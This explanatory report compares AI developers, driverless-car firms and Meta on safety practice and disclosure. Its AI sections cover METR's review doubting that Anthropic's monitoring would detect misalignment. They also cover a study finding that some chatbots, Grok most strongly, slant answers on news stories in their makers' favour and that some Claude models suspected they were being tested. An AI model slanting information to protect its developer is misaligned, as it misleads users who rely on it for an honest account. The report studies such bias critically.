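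Most enterprise firms did worse. IBM scored 53%, the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere 43%. Palantir, which sells data software to governments and companies, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, both scored 37%. These six firms and Amazon average 48%, while the four hybrids at the top average 78%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the points for red-teaming every danger on the list and for sharing information with the government. Both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models to assess the risks.

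The comparison is somewhat unfair to enterprise firms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some commitments suit companies that build powerful models better than companies that supply data or software. For example, three indicators concern the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model. IBM publishes the weights of its main model, so it has less to guard. Even without those three indicators, OpenAI would score 85% and IBM 59%.

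Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, predicts the scores better than customer type does. Its six members at the time took the top six places. The forum's advice on carrying out safety commitments may have helped them, but they also build some of the most capable models and attract the most attention from governments. The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

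Newer grades cover more safety practices but fewer kinds of company. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including testing for dangerous abilities, rules for handling severe risks, and protection for whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, chose companies mainly for the capability of their models. None of the four enterprise firms in the transparency index was included, so the grades cannot show whether such firms are more careful.

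Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). The Chinese firms Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. Anthropic leans most towards business customers, so its lead fits what Amodei's argument would predict, but it is only 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI. The gap between OpenAI and xAI, which both have a large public audience, is more than four times as wide.

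The table compares the eight developers from the start of the report on all three measures.

| Developer | Type | White House commitments, 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency, 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Safety grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hybrid, leaning to consumers | 83% | 35 | C |
| Anthropic | Hybrid, leaning to businesses | 80% | 46 | C+ |
| Google | Hybrid | 77% | 41 | C |
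| Amazon | Enterprise | 67% | 39 | Not graded |
| Meta | Consumer-facing | 67% | 31 | D+ |
| IBM | Enterprise | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| Cohere | Enterprise | 43% | Declined | Not graded |
| xAI | Consumer-facing, with a smaller business side | Did not sign | 14 | F |

IBM's score depends heavily on what is being measured. The company is almost completely open about a modest model but has published little about defences against catastrophic misuse, perhaps because its models pose less of that danger. Amazon's middling results on both measures suggest that having business customers is not enough to make a company open or unusually careful.

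The safety grades also have weaknesses, since the experts relied mostly on public documents and had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, because culture is hard to observe from outside. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence development for now, so the grades partly reflect a view about policy. Cooperation may raise scores here too, since the five companies that returned the institute's questionnaire took the top five places.

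The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of these firms made a pause depend on what competitors did. Because the four have such different customers, competition is a likelier explanation for the shift than customer type.

### A closer look at Anthropic

Public documents show only what a company chooses to publish. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed an unredacted copy of an Anthropic report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work.

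In October 2026 METR published another review, of part of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

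METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and because of them it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The best-graded company therefore looked worse to reviewers who could see more. Other developers' public records may also make them look better than they are, and nobody can tell from the grades by how much. However, Anthropic did let an outside group examine withheld material and publish an unfavourable verdict, and few of the indicators measure that kind of openness.

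In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. That fits both the company's top ranking in the safety index and METR's criticism. Neither the ranking nor the criticism establishes that Anthropic's safety culture comes from serving business customers.

Firms with other kinds of customers have also given METR access. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Meta depends on the public and advertisers, so a firm evidently doesn't have to sell to businesses to accept this kind of scrutiny.

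### Models that defend their makers

A company's chatbot can also influence what the public learns, since people now ask chatbots about the news. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down scandals about the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies a total of 206 negative news stories about those companies. With 25 prompts, they asked the models questions such as whether a story was accurate or what it showed about the chief executive. Other AI models then rated how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

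Some models' responses are kinder to all companies, and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore estimated separate effects for the model, the story, the prompt and the judge, and measured loyalty as how much kinder a model's responses were to its own maker after accounting for those effects. Suppose Claude's responses are rated 0.05 points harsher than other models' on stories about other companies, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the same as theirs on stories about Anthropic. Claude's loyalty score is then 0.05, even though its responses are not rated kinder than other models' on either set of stories. To test whether chance could produce such scores, Finke and Casper reshuffled the unexplained part of the ratings a million times.

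| Developer | Estimated loyalty | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, while the last three are compatible with no loyalty at all. In one of the most favourable answers, xAI's Grok 4.3 responded to a post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's views before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. It advised the user that no change in behaviour was needed and praised xAI for its transparency and speed.

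The loyalty that developers' models showed does not follow customer type. xAI and Meta both depend on the public, yet xAI's models showed the most loyalty and Meta's showed none. Anthropic and OpenAI lean towards different customers but have similar scores. Google sells to everyone, and its models showed no measurable effect. Finke and Casper did not test any enterprise firm.

They could not determine the cause. A developer might train its model to protect the company deliberately, or by accident, for instance by including employees' favourable writing in the training data. Anthropic instructs Claude in its published principles to be cautious about actions that could harm the company's reputation, which could encourage such answers. That would be a design choice, not necessarily a response to pressure from consumers or businesses.

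The newest model showed the least bias towards its developer at each of the four companies with a clear effect. The bias may have fallen, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. At least 23 answers from Claude models included suspicions of a test, mostly doubts that an unfamiliar story about Anthropic was real. Even a slight bias could soften a public backlash if enough people ask a company's own chatbot whether criticism of the company is fair.

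## Driverless cars and trucks

Driverless vehicles have accidents in public, and companies must report some of them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA has required these reports since 2021 under a rule called the Standing General Order. Cruise and Waymo built robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Tesla runs robotaxis and also sells cars to private drivers. Aurora sells driverless haulage to freight companies. The order covers all four companies, so it can't explain differences in how open they are.

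### The Cruise crash

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a San Francisco company, in 2016, and Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull out of the lane after a side impact, so the car moved again and dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

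Outsiders know about the company's next three weeks mainly from an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. The first headlines blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise had video of the Nissan's part within minutes, and its managers spent the night trying to correct the story. "We are under siege," one of them wrote. The company later counted 165 pieces of press coverage, its largest spike for any incident.

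At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity told colleagues in a group chat that the car had driven on after the collision. By the time Cruise began to brief officials that morning, more than 100 employees had heard that the car had dragged the woman it hit. Senior managers discussed whether to correct the company's press statement and decided not to, partly to avoid more news stories. Press officers kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped completely as soon as it hit her. They also showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging.

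Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole event and then wait for questions. While preparing for the NHTSA briefing, one of Cruise's lawyers called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Nobody mentioned it to NHTSA, and the video kept freezing because of an employee's home internet connection. The briefings for the mayor's office and for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, went much the same way. After the DMV briefing, an employee wrote that Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask". The video played properly only at a fourth meeting, with the city's transport, police and fire departments, and officials there immediately asked about the dragging.

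Cruise also left the dragging out of the first two crash reports it sent to NHTSA. The public learned of it on 6 October, when *Forbes* quoted a local politician. The DMV said it found out from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until it could fix the fault. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Bad press had made the company guarded within hours, but it kept the cars running for three weeks, until the DMV took away its permit. Cruise then stopped driverless rides nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

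### The inquiry and its critics

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It also found that managers had been so fixated on correcting the press coverage that they gave officials and reporters the facts about the Nissan but omitted other important facts.

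The documents are strong evidence of what employees knew and when, because the employees wrote the messages before anyone was investigating them. The finding on intent is weaker because Cruise and GM were paying for the inquiry, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators who said that Cruise had misled them. The firm also could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, thought the report was not critical enough. In his view Cruise clearly misled the public, and at some point began to do so intentionally. He noticed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, although GM was also a client. GM evidently influenced what Cruise disclosed, since it urged Cruise to include the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, which was the first time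 Cruise told the agency about it in writing. Smith also objected to the heavy redactions in the technical appendix, which conceal even the number of cameras on the car.

Another view, from inside the technology industry, is that most of this conduct is ordinary there. Large technology firms often manage a story in the same way, and they seldom publish a 200-page inquiry into a single incident, so by that standard Cruise was more open than most. If this is right, Cruise differed from other technology firms more in its regulators, who were entitled to the facts and could close the business, than in its habits.

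### Small fines and a lost permit

Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid another $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. That admission is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's finding on intent, at least for the written reports.

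The three payments total about $2.1 million. GM had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The suspension did much more damage than the fines. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff and never resumed driverless rides. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise was losing large sums before the crash, so GM might have given up anyway, but a company without a permit in its home city had little chance of catching up with Waymo.

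This differs from the pollution cases, in which firms that harmed third parties lost little beyond their legal penalties. The injured woman was not a Cruise customer, but the DMV could act on her behalf by withdrawing a permit that Cruise needed to serve anyone in California.

### What Waymo publishes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, serves the same kind of customer as Cruise did and publishes far more about its crashes than the law requires. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

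| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. These figures count every crash of the given type, regardless of who was at fault.

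Waymo produced the comparison itself, but others can check much of it. The crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and Waymo lists which reports it put in each category. The human figures are less certain because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, which makes its own cars look better. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, still almost four times Waymo's. Waymo does not correct the human rates of airbag deployments and serious injuries.

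The federal order does not require companies to publish how far their cars drive, but Waymo does so voluntarily. This is its most useful disclosure, because without the mileage, a growing fleet will appear more dangerous simply for having more crashes.

In 2022 Waymo went to court to stop the DMV from releasing parts of the company's permit application, including details of how its cars handle emergencies, and a judge sided with Waymo. The company is open about its results but more guarded about its methods, which might help a competitor.

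### Faults that crash rates miss

Late 2026 was a bad time for Waymo despite its low crash rates. In June it had recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A recall of this kind is usually a software update, so the cars don't need to go to a garage.

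The problem recurred, and on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and a video of it spread on social media. Waymo replied that the construction site incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

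The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets. This was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes and the other for vehicles failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

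Waymo's cars showed a similar weakness around school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars sometimes drove past. NHTSA began to investigate in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta. Waymo told the agency that it had installed corrected software on every affected car by 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date, according to The Machine Record. On 6 November 2026 the agency therefore opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The blog Bot Mutiny (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The blog also found that the public version of NHTSA's filing conceals the total number of incidents.

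All of this is consistent with the crash rates. Waymo's comparison uses human crashes on surface streets and leaves out freeways. A car that passes a school bus without touching anyone doesn't add to a crash count, even though a child might have been stepping into the road. These faults came to light because bystanders filmed them and officials complained, so a company that publishes excellent crash data can still have dangerous habits that its data don't measure.

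Waymo's nationwide pause went further than the law required, which is some evidence that exposure to the public makes a firm careful. However, the pause came after the DMV's order, and Waymo may have expected regulators elsewhere to follow California's example.

### What Tesla withholds

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, initially with an employee in each car to monitor it. Tesla filed the required crash reports but asked NHTSA to keep the narrative of every crash confidential, although Waymo and the other operators had published theirs. The public versions of Tesla's reports gave basic facts, such as the date and the severity of any injury, with the narrative blacked out. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the narratives came out, because competitors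 could use them to judge its progress.

In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives, which described fairly mild crashes. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla, often while it was standing still. Another involved a dog, which ran away afterwards. In the other eight, the Tesla touched something stationary, such as a fence, a chain or an electricity pole. An employee was steering the car remotely in two of those eight, and in one of the two the car went up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Only two of the 17 caused a reported injury.

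Electrek calls the secrecy a "self-inflicted wound" because the details would have made Tesla's record look better from the start. It had repeatedly criticised the redactions, but whether criticism prompted the release is unclear. The change seems to have lasted. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that the narrative was public when a Tesla robotaxi hit a pothole in Dallas in September 2026 and a passenger reported seeking medical care. Tesla also told NHTSA in a report on a Houston crash that a remote operator had been driving. It was the third such crash among 22 reports, according to Electrek (2026).

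Crash rates for Tesla's robotaxis are much less precise than Waymo's. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) uses reports up to January 2026, and its figures work out to a crash about every 57,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark for ordinary drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because robotaxi operators have to report light bumps that a private driver might ignore, but Tesla also had a person in the car who could intervene. Tesla's two injuries are too few for a useful comparison with Waymo's injury rate.

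Tesla is still secretive about its driver-assistance systems, which private owners use and which require the driver's attention. NHTSA's order covers crashes with these systems too. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, October 2026) reports that the company told NHTSA driver assistance was engaged when a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man, but redacted its report. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company also withheld the reasons two Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes before fatal crashes.

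These systems account for far more crash reports than the robotaxis do. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla disclosed 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. Owners are also using the systems more, so that count alone cannot show whether the systems are becoming more dangerous. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. It adds that city driving, which is harder, makes up a growing share of those miles. Part of the rise could reflect where people use the system.

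The Cybercab, a Tesla robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. That day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). US carmakers certify their own vehicles. Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) found that the public version of the reply contains no information.

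In October NHTSA also began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. There is little evidence so far. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos and no crashes.

### Aurora and the truck maker

Aurora's customers are haulage and logistics companies, which can examine a safety claim more closely than a taxi passenger can. In 2021 Aurora published the framework of its safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to use. The main claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five narrower claims support it, including that the vehicle drives proficiently and that it stays safe when a part fails. Engineers divide each claim into smaller ones until they can test them. For example, one claim under proficient driving might be that the truck keeps a safe distance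 when a car cuts in, supported by results from simulations and a test track.

Aurora has published its framework, so outsiders can look for missing claims, but they cannot see most of the evidence, and Aurora itself decides when the argument is complete. Waymo also uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, so this approach is not limited to firms with business customers.

Aurora completed its safety case for the route between Dallas and Houston in April 2025 and began hauling freight there without a driver. Its first customers were Uber Freight and Hirschbach Motor Lines. In May the truck maker PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because the trucks contained some prototype parts. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said publicly that safety did not require this, but the company agreed. An observer had been riding in the back of the cab on some trips,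 and Aurora moved that person to the front.

No crash, scandal or regulator's order preceded PACCAR's request. PACCAR understood the truck better than any member of the public could, and Aurora depended on it for vehicles. PACCAR also had a reputation to protect and could face legal liability if one of its trucks killed someone. Pressure from an expert business partner led to more caution here, which could protect other road users as well as the buyer's cargo. It is less clear how much safety the request added, since Aurora maintained that the observer did not drive.

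However, PACCAR was a supplier, and the customers had been willing to send their freight without anyone in the driver's seat. The example therefore supports the idea that expert business partners can impose caution, but it is weak evidence that business buyers will.

TuSimple, another company in the same business, shows that having freight customers does not guarantee candour. In April 2022 a truck running its software swerved across a highway in Arizona and hit a concrete barrier, injuring no one. TuSimple blamed human error, but an internal report that reached the press showed that the truck had followed a steering command that was more than two minutes old, which the software should have deleted. Outside experts responded that a safe system would not have let a person's mistake cause such a crash.

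### How much customer type explains

Customer type explains little of the difference in disclosure. Cruise, Waymo and Tesla all offered rides to the public, but Cruise hid the worst part of a crash, Waymo published its mileage, and Tesla withheld its crash narratives for almost a year. If serving the public determined how open a firm was, these three should have been more alike. Aurora, which sells to businesses, published detailed crash narratives as Waymo did, according to EVXL. With so few companies, a modest effect of customer type could easily go unnoticed.

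The reporting order explains more, especially the minimum that every firm discloses. Tesla could redact what happened in a crash but could not hide that there had been one. The order also let NHTSA punish omissions, and it fined Cruise for what its reports left out, not for hitting the woman. In Lyon and Maxwell's disclosure model, a firm can stay silent because outsiders are unsure whether it has the facts. The order weakens that excuse because outsiders know that it does. The order's main gaps are that it permits redactions and does not require firms to report mileage or dangerous driving that ends without a crash.

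Permits seem to influence companies' conduct the most. California could stop Cruise's cars in a day and take Waymo's off the freeways, whereas Texas required no comparable permit when Tesla started there. Visible harm makes it easier for regulators to use that power. Bystanders can film a robotaxi passing a school bus, and a crash leaves police records and injured people who can talk. Passengers could have refused to ride, but they had little to do with these interventions. The decisive pressure on Cruise and Waymo came from officials acting for other people on the road.

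Business relationships may still affect when a company comes under pressure. PACCAR could object to a prototype part before anything had gone wrong, and GM could press Cruise to tell NHTSA about the dragging when Cruise's own managers had not done so. Members of the public usually learn of such problems only after a crash.

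## Meta's research on harm to its users

Nobody can film Instagram making a teenager depressed the way a bystander can film a robotaxi passing a school bus. To find out whether Instagram has this effect, researchers have to survey many users, or change the app for some of them and compare the groups. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021, can do this research far more easily than outsiders can, so the public depends on what the company chooses to study, write down and publish.

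### The contagion experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from one group's news feeds and some negative posts from another's. The effects were tiny: people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive ones. Nobody had asked the users for their consent. The experiment caused an international outcry, and the journal's editor published an expression of concern.

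Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, admitted that October that the company had been unprepared for the reaction. He announced that a panel of senior staff from research, engineering, law, privacy and policy would review studies on sensitive subjects more closely. The panel gave users some protection, but it also let the company's lawyers and policy staff influence what researchers could do. Facebook's routine product tests also changed what people saw without asking them. Those tests caused no comparable outcry, largely because Facebook did not publish them, so a manager could reasonably have concluded that publishing was the mistake.

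### Haugen's leak

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Senators had already asked for such research, and Facebook had told them it kept the work confidential to promote "frank and open dialogue", according to Fortune (2021).

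The surveys recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram's effects, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Facebook complained, with some justification, that the press had exaggerated the findings. Among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram, but Fortune's column applied those percentages to all users.

The day after the first story, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emailed his senior managers that he was considering "whether we should change our approach to research". Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of an article from The Verge, quotes the email. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple did not seem to study harm to its users and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube ignored such harm to avoid attention. He also wrote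 that Meta appeared to have more child abuse material than its competitors because it reported more.

At least two managers wanted the research to continue. Javier Olivan called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to problems that clearly correlated with use of Meta's products. Another manager, Guy Rosen, then set out several options. The most extreme was to disband the teams that studied sensitive subjects and hire outsiders when necessary. The managers chose to centralise the teams instead, which made it easier to control who saw their work.

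The emails are unusually direct evidence that a backlash can make a firm consider learning less about harm to its users. They also show that Meta rejected the most drastic option. After the emails were released, Meta said publicly that it was proud of its research and had used it to make improvements, including more protective accounts for teenagers.

Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, told Fortune (2021) that the company had a "siege mentality" and was becoming less responsive to internal criticism. Facebook had fired her the previous year, so she had no inside view of its response to Haugen's leak. Still, employees will be less willing to report problems if their company treats those who do as potential leakers.

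### Halted and altered studies

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that a boy in Germany told researchers strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, and that a manager ordered the recording deleted. Critics also accused Meta of no longer collecting data that showed children under ten using its virtual worlds, according to Improve the News' *Meta Faces Whistleblower Claims Over VR Child Safety Research*.

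Meta replied that the allegations relied on selectively leaked documents and that it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected without parental consent from children under 13. That constraint is real, and a New Mexico judge later found that federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to apply age-verification tools to children under 13. But a company can delete a child's personal details and still record that the incident took place.

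Two months later, a court unsealed a brief from school districts and other plaintiffs suing Meta. It described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The company said the study's method was flawed and that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up. Expectations can distort an experiment like this because participants know whether they have stopped using Facebook. Mercury ended before Haugen's leak, so the leak cannot be why Meta ended it.

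The results of a similar experiment did reach the public because outsiders controlled them. Meta worked with 17 academics on studies of the 2020 US election and gave up any authority to restrict their findings, as Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) explains. One of these studies, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025), compared people who left Facebook for six weeks with people who left for only one. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. This effect is small but in the same direction as Mercury's reported result.

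Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, thought the studies were rigorous but told Tech Policy Press that they had "independence by permission". Meta had agreed to this collaboration before the leak and had no obligation to agree to another.

The best evidence that Meta's lawyers altered research comes from a court in Washington, DC. Communications between a company and its lawyers are normally privileged, so opponents in a lawsuit cannot see them, but the privilege does not cover advice sought to further a crime or fraud. Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to apply that exception. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that she wrote that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm,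 judge rules* dates the four documents at issue from November 2022 to July 2023, after the leak. Meta called them routine and appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client.

Other judges have ruled differently on this kind of evidence. In January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that the crime-fraud exception did not cover certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In June a magistrate judge reached a similar conclusion about lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*).

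Meta still studies harm to its users. During the 2023–24 school year, it surveyed 1,149 teenagers and found that those who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw about three times as much content related to eating disorders as other teenagers. Reuters made the findings public in October 2025. Meta had marked the study as not to be shared without permission, even inside the company. An analyst at Meta defended this kind of secrecy to a Tennessee jury in August 2026. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, he said the leak had taught him that outsiders would misinterpret and misrepresent the research.

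### The 2026 trials

Meta's users and advertisers had mostly stayed through all of this, and the company made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025. Courts put more pressure on it. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram, Newsday (2026) reported. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August a judge added $567 million, mostly for treatment services. The total is less than six days of Meta's profit. Newsday's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the share price fell by less than half a percent after the second ruling. Meta said it would appeal.

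A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age eleven. The jurors saw an internal memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram, whose minimum age was 13, as to competing apps, according to The Public's Radio (2026). They found both companies negligent, voting ten to two on every question, Good Morning America (2026) reported. The companies had argued that nobody can blame an app for something as complex as mental illness, and Meta has appealed.

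The largest case began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineer who had worked on child safety, testified that Meta could have identified users it suspected of being under 13, perhaps millions of them, but followed a "don't ask, don't tell" policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with the attorneys general of nearly every state without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta will pay $12 billion, and about $5 billion more if its competitors accept similar terms.

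The documents show that Meta's staff knew many children used Instagram and that some of them reported harm. They are weaker evidence of how much harm Instagram caused, because a manager's worried message doesn't measure it. The two verdicts are also being challenged, and the Oakland jury did not reach a verdict because of the settlement.

### What became safer

Within two weeks of the first story about Haugen's documents, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. Later that year, Instagram introduced reminders to take a break, which users could ignore. Few young people used the feature, and Fortune (2026) reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, objected in court when a lawyer dwelt on the low usage.

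Meta introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024, three years after the leak and after dozens of states had sued the company. The accounts rely less on teenagers' willpower. They are private by default and limit who can send messages, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the main settings.

The most detailed outside test of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), rated 30 of 47 tools as ineffective or no longer available. Nine others helped but had limitations, and eight worked as Meta had described. Béjar carried out the test with researchers from New York University and Northeastern University and several campaign groups. Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools and that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. The team was not neutral, since Béjar has testified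 against Meta in several trials and the campaign groups wanted stricter laws. However, the team used ordinary accounts, so outsiders can repeat its tests, while Meta's figures come from data that only Meta holds.

The settlement goes further than Teen Accounts. Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). If competitors accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. In its announcement, Meta (2026) urged TikTok and YouTube to join. Meta evidently fears losing teenagers to apps without these limits, so competition makes it less willing to adopt stricter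 protections alone.

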